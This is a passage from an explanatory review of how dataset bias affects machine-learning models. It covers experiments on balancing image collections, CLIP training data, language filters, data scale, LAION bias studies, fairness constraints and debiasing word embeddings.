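The obvious objection to this research is that its biases are known in advance, unlike those in real data. A researcher who sets $\beta_m$ knows that the data have measurement bias, knows how much, and can score every model against the true outcomes. A developer with a real dataset lacks this information. Baumann concedes that people usually cannot tell which type of bias affects their data and that their interpretation rests on prior assumptions.

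A wrong assumption can do damage. If the employer applied the rule about careless clerks to a file that was accurate, the corrected model would classify half the women as qualified when only 30 per cent were. The employer might then give skilled work to women without the training, and nobody would look into why the courses had turned women away.

A developer also cannot reliably infer which bias caused a model's errors, because the same bias can produce different patterns of error. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) deliberately mislabelled 25 per cent of the positive cases in one group of patients as negative, trained disease classifiers on several image collections, and tested them on correct labels. Where the images made the two groups easy to tell apart, performance fell most for the mislabelled group. Where they did not, performance for that group largely recovered,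 because the model learned from the other group's correct labels. In one collection, performance for the other group also fell significantly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* similarly warns that results broken down by group may not show whether biased labels have caused a gap between groups or a general decline.

Simulations are still useful despite this objection. They can show that a remedy fails even when the developer has diagnosed the bias correctly, and how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do. However, they cannot establish how common each bias is in real data, or that a real bias is as simple as a fixed subtraction.

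Some datasets fall between simulation and ordinary practice. Adriaensen and colleagues also used records of 856 students whose exam results were known. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict from the records who would pass. The biased labels were therefore real human judgements that could be checked against the exam results. The method again predicted who had passed better than the other remedies did. However, it fell further short of a model trained on the true results than it had with invented data, probably because the judgements contained other biases that its rules left out. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the models against the biased judgements instead, the other remedies appeared better.

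## What happens to the model when the data are changed

If biased data cause biased predictions, changing the data should change the predictions. Each repair to a dataset therefore tests this idea, and the result is easiest to interpret if nothing else changes. Larrazabal and colleagues' X-ray study met this condition by using training sets of the same size. Many repairs don't meet it, because removing records to balance a dataset also makes it smaller.

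### Balancing image collections

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried the simplest repair, removing pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each object or activity. They used COCO and imSitu, the two image collections in which Zhao and colleagues had measured bias amplification. Their models had to name the objects or the activity, but not the person's sex.

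To measure amplification in such models, the researchers trained one program to predict a person's sex from the labels alone and another to predict it from the model's output. If plates appear more often in pictures of women, for example, the label "plate" is a clue. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the labels until these were as inaccurate as the model. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Amplification is the difference between the two programs' success rates.

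| Training pictures | Number | Sex guessed from labels | Sex guessed from output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing the data hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used unlabelled cues. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear more often with women, it will then predict cooking too often for women, even if the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

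The result is weaker evidence against balancing than it looks. In COCO, the model's output revealed less about sex after balancing, and amplification stayed the same only because the labels also revealed less. The balanced collections were also much smaller, and the models trained on them were less accurate. The programs that guessed sex received detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no values from the labels, so some of the measured amplification may come from the extra detail.

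Changing what the model learned worked better. The researchers penalised the model during training whenever another network could infer sex from its internal features. With the original COCO pictures, the penalty cut amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 and lowered a standard accuracy score only slightly, from 53.8 to 52.5. Combining the penalty with balancing cut amplification to 2.5 points but lowered the accuracy score to 39.0.

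### Balancing pictures and captions

Later studies examine models like CLIP, the OpenAI model that Sun and colleagues used to analyse Sora's videos. These CLIP models learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. A developer can then classify a new picture by checking which of several captions fits it best.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 such models, most of them to compare original with balanced data. Their method gives each training example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the example is to stay in the data. Let $s$ be 1 if the picture shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let $\pi$ be the share of women the developer wants, and let $y$ be 1 if the example concerns a certain occupation. The weights should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

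$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\big] = 0.$$

Suppose a collection has 80 pictures of male pilots and 20 of female pilots, and $\pi$ is one half. The condition holds if the developer keeps all the pictures of women and a quarter of the pictures of men, which leaves 20 of each. A similar condition sets the overall share of women.

The researchers measured whether the model leaned towards "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose either, and how much more strongly it linked an occupation with one sex. Balancing the data reduced both effects. The lean towards "man" depended mostly on the last data the model received, even if these made up only a tenth of the training. The link with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late. A developer who balances only the final stage of training may therefore fix the lean towards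 "man" without removing most of the model's stereotypes about occupations.

They also tried to deal with unlabelled cues by balancing objects such as computers and briefcases. This helped with the default but made the link with occupations worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

In another test, the researchers showed models one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. With everyday photographs, the difference in how often the model chose each sex for the most lopsided occupation was 28.4 percentage points before balancing and 20.5 after, so it still chose one sex about 60 per cent of the time. Balancing slightly improved these models' general accuracy, although it had made the earlier models less accurate at searching for matching pictures and captions.

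Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, offer a clue to why some of the bias remains. They used software to label the apparent sex of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web pictures with captions, then counted how often men and women appeared with particular words. A simple linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The rest may come from cues the counts missed, errors in the labels or training itself. The researchers did not change the data, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that balancing direct links between words and sex could remove much of the bias while leaving a substantial remainder.

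### Filters that remove people

Developers often filter web data before training, for instance by keeping only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by training models on English-only data and on data from the whole web. They trained three models on each version of the data, using 10 billion examples per model. In one version of the worldwide data, they translated all captions into English, so that it differed from the English-only version in its pictures but not in its language.

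| Test | English-only data | Worldwide data, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The household objects come from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs that records each home's monthly income. The English-only model correctly named 29.9 per cent of objects in homes with incomes of up to $200 a month and 62.4 per cent in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on translated worldwide data, so the English-only filter caused some of the gap, but most of it remained without the filter. Part of the narrowing may reflect lower accuracy in richer homes, because accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe.

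The order of training also mattered. Models first trained on data filtered to English only stayed worse on the tests of cultural diversity, even after further training on worldwide data. Models that started with worldwide data and finished with English matched the English-only models on ImageNet and recognised more landmarks.

Filters can have similar effects even when they don't select by group or language. *FairDeDup* (2024) examined the removal of near-duplicate images from LAION-400M, a common way to make training cheaper. Models trained on half of the data did about as well on ImageNet, but in some cases the gap between men and women grew, which a test of overall accuracy would not have shown. A version of the procedure designed for fairness reduced the gap.

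### More data of the same kind

Another common suggestion is to collect more data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using datasets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest. All models trained on 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller sets were repeated more often. The amount of computing and the make-up of the data therefore stayed the same, which makes the study a good test of the effect of the amount of data.

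Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard Western tests but helped on tests of cultural diversity. A medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. Languages that are rare on the web also benefited more than common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up 0.036 per cent of the data, which is 3.6 million pairs in the smaller set and 36 million in the larger.

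Gender bias did not decrease as the training sample grew. At every sample size, the models associated a random ImageNet picture with "male" rather than "female" about 85 per cent of the time, and the links they made between sex and occupation did not weaken. This fits the earlier distinction between a group's count and its share, because the larger sample has ten times as many Telugu captions but the same proportions of men and women.

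Wang and colleagues write that scale also reduced gaps in accuracy between groups. Their figures support this for regions but hardly for income. More data taught the models more about poorer places, but the Dollar Street gap in accuracy between rich and poor homes changed little. As the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, that gap went from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest.

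Changing the proportions had a clearer effect on languages. When the researchers raised each of seven rare languages to 1 per cent of the data, results for those languages improved considerably, while those for common languages fell only slightly. But filtering the pairs for quality with an existing CLIP model improved results on Western tests and worsened them on tests of cultural diversity.

### When a larger dataset makes things worse

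Studies of LAION are less encouraging. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has 2 billion pairs. They gave the models standardised photographs of 597 people and eight possible labels, including "human being", "criminal" and the names of several apes. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised the probability of "criminal" by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men in the larger models, but lowered it by 20 and 47 per cent in the smaller ones.

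*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier comparison, found that the share of Black women's faces for which "criminal" was the top label rose from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent with the larger dataset. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the same study found that the rate of hateful and stereotyped text was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger dataset.

These results do not contradict the experiment with 100 billion pairs, because LAION-2B differs from LAION-400M in more than size. Both collections keep a picture only if an existing model gives its match with the caption a high enough score, and the minimum was lower for LAION-2B (0.28) than for LAION-400M (0.30). Birhane and colleagues also could not control training details such as the number of passes through the data, and they acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse the results. They still attribute the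 harm to scale. The comparison supports the claim that a larger web collection can be worse more strongly than it supports the claim that size is the cause.

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. They measured skew, the relative difference between groups in how often a model applies a label. If a model labels 12 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. The table gives the skew for crime-related labels, with the result for race averaged over pairs of groups.

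| Photographs | Model | Sex, 400 million | Sex, 2 billion | Race, 400 million | Race, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Smaller | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| FairFace | Larger | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| PATA | Smaller | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| PATA | Larger | 3.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Skew rose in six of the eight comparisons, a more mixed result than the paper's summary suggests. The models applied these labels to only 3 to 8 per cent of the photographs, so a few faces can change the skew a lot. But racial skew rose in the larger model on both sets, in line with what Birhane and colleagues found.

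*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of training dataset was the best predictor of a model's bias, and the model's design made little difference.

### A constraint that compensates for bad records

A developer may be able to correct a model trained on wrong labels or a skewed sample without correcting the records. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied equal opportunity, a rule that requires a lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. They proved that, under certain conditions, the model that is most accurate on the biased data among those that obey this rule is also the most accurate on the true data.

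Suppose the best possible rule approves half of each group, and that two-thirds of the people it approves and one-third of those it refuses would repay. Suppose also that a random two-thirds of group B's repayers are missing from the data.

| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the best rule: repay / default | 600 / 300 | 60 / 30 | 20 / 30 |
| Refused by the best rule: repay / default | 300 / 600 | 30 / 60 | 10 / 60 |

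Measured on the file, the best rule makes 40 errors in group B, because it approves 30 people who defaulted and refuses 10 who repaid. A rule that refuses everyone in group B makes only 30 errors, so ordinary training produces a model that refuses the whole group.

Equal opportunity prevents this. The best rule approves two-thirds of the repayers in each group (600 of 900 in group A and 20 of the 30 in group B's file). The rates match because the missing repayers disappeared at random, so the best rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased file. A model that refuses all of group B approves none of its repayers, so it would have to refuse all of group A's repayers too. Refusing everyone in both groups makes 930 errors, against 640 for the best rule, so training now produces the best rule.

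Requiring equal selection rates would not work here because it would exclude the best rule, which approves half of group A but only 50 of the 120 people in group B's file, or 42 per cent. Equal opportunity also works if clerks randomly record some of group B's repayers as defaulters, because the best rule still approves the same share of those recorded as repayers.

Blum and Stangl make demanding assumptions: the groups truly repay at equal rates, the best rule is equally accurate for both, its errors are random, group A is large enough and data are unlimited. If the missing repayers were mostly those with unusual incomes, the two-thirds in the example would no longer match. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate model is fair and, in a technical sense, robust. But a developer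 with only the biased file cannot verify that this model is fair.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

Some developers edit what the model has learned instead of changing the data. In a word embedding, they can find a direction that separates words such as "he" and "she" and remove it from words that should be neutral. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods of reducing gender bias in embeddings. Both substantially reduced bias by the methods' own definition, but gender could still be recovered from the distances between the supposedly neutral words.

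Suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word, and the first measures how male the word is. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.8) and "engineer" is (0.6, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral on the male–female scale. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still share a second number of 0.8, while that of "engineer" is −0.7, so a program told that one of the first two is stereotypically female can predict that the other is too. The X-ray models in Askari and Golnari's study kept information about sex in a similar way.

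Editing can also reduce one problem while making another worse. Al Sahili and colleagues removed sex and race directions from the text side of a small CLIP model. On FairFace, the skew between men and women for crime-related labels fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but the skew between racial groups rose from 1.81 to 2.95. The share of all faces that received a crime-related label also rose, from 8 to 28 per cent, so the gap between men and women narrowed partly because the model gave these labels to more people of both sexes.

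### Retraining on newer data

None of these experiments varied only the age of the data, so there is only indirect evidence on whether retraining on newer data, the obvious repair for temporal bias, restores fairness or just accuracy. Ding and colleagues' rough comparison of income models from 1994 and 2018 suggests that it improves accuracy but not fairness. The newer model identified a larger share of the high earners among both white and Black people, but the gap between the two groups did not narrow.

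The experiments on the order of training suggest that if newer data act like balanced data, a short round of retraining could update a model's general expectations, such as how many people in a picture are likely to be women, but leave much of what it learned about particular occupations unchanged. A developer would have to test both after retraining.

### Which repair suits which bias

The repairs differ in which biases they can reduce, so choosing among them depends on knowing how the data came to be biased.

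| Repair | What it can reduce | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing groups and labels | Representation bias and unwanted links between group and label | Links through cues nobody labelled |
| Removing a harmful filter | Representation bias caused by the filter | Gaps in what people put online |
| More data of the same kind | Errors from too few examples | Skewed proportions and wrong labels |
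| Equal-opportunity constraint | Some label errors and selective sampling | Errors that are not random |
| Editing learned features | Some of the effects of attribute bias | Information in combinations of features |
| Newer data | Temporal bias | Historical bias that persists, and measurement bias |

No repair in the table is specific to historical bias. Balancing comes closest, but when the original data are accurate, it makes them describe a different world from the one they recorded. Someone has to decide what that world should look like, and they do so by choosing the number $\pi$ in the balancing formula. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave $\pi$ open because the right value depends on the context, and they do not discuss which links between groups and occupations are acceptable.

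Suppose one pilot in ten is a woman. A developer could set the share of women in pictures of pilots to 10 per cent, to match the workforce, or to 50 per cent, so that a picture search does not suggest flying is a job for men. An experiment can measure how closely the model follows either target and how much accuracy it loses, but it cannot determine which target is just.

The best target can also differ between decisions about the same people. Suppose the employer's file from the earlier example is accurate because the training courses did turn women away. Raising the share of qualified women in it from 30 to 50 per cent would mislead a manager who needs someone qualified to operate a machine today. But it could be reasonable for a manager offering training places who wants to know who would have qualified if the courses had been open to everyone.
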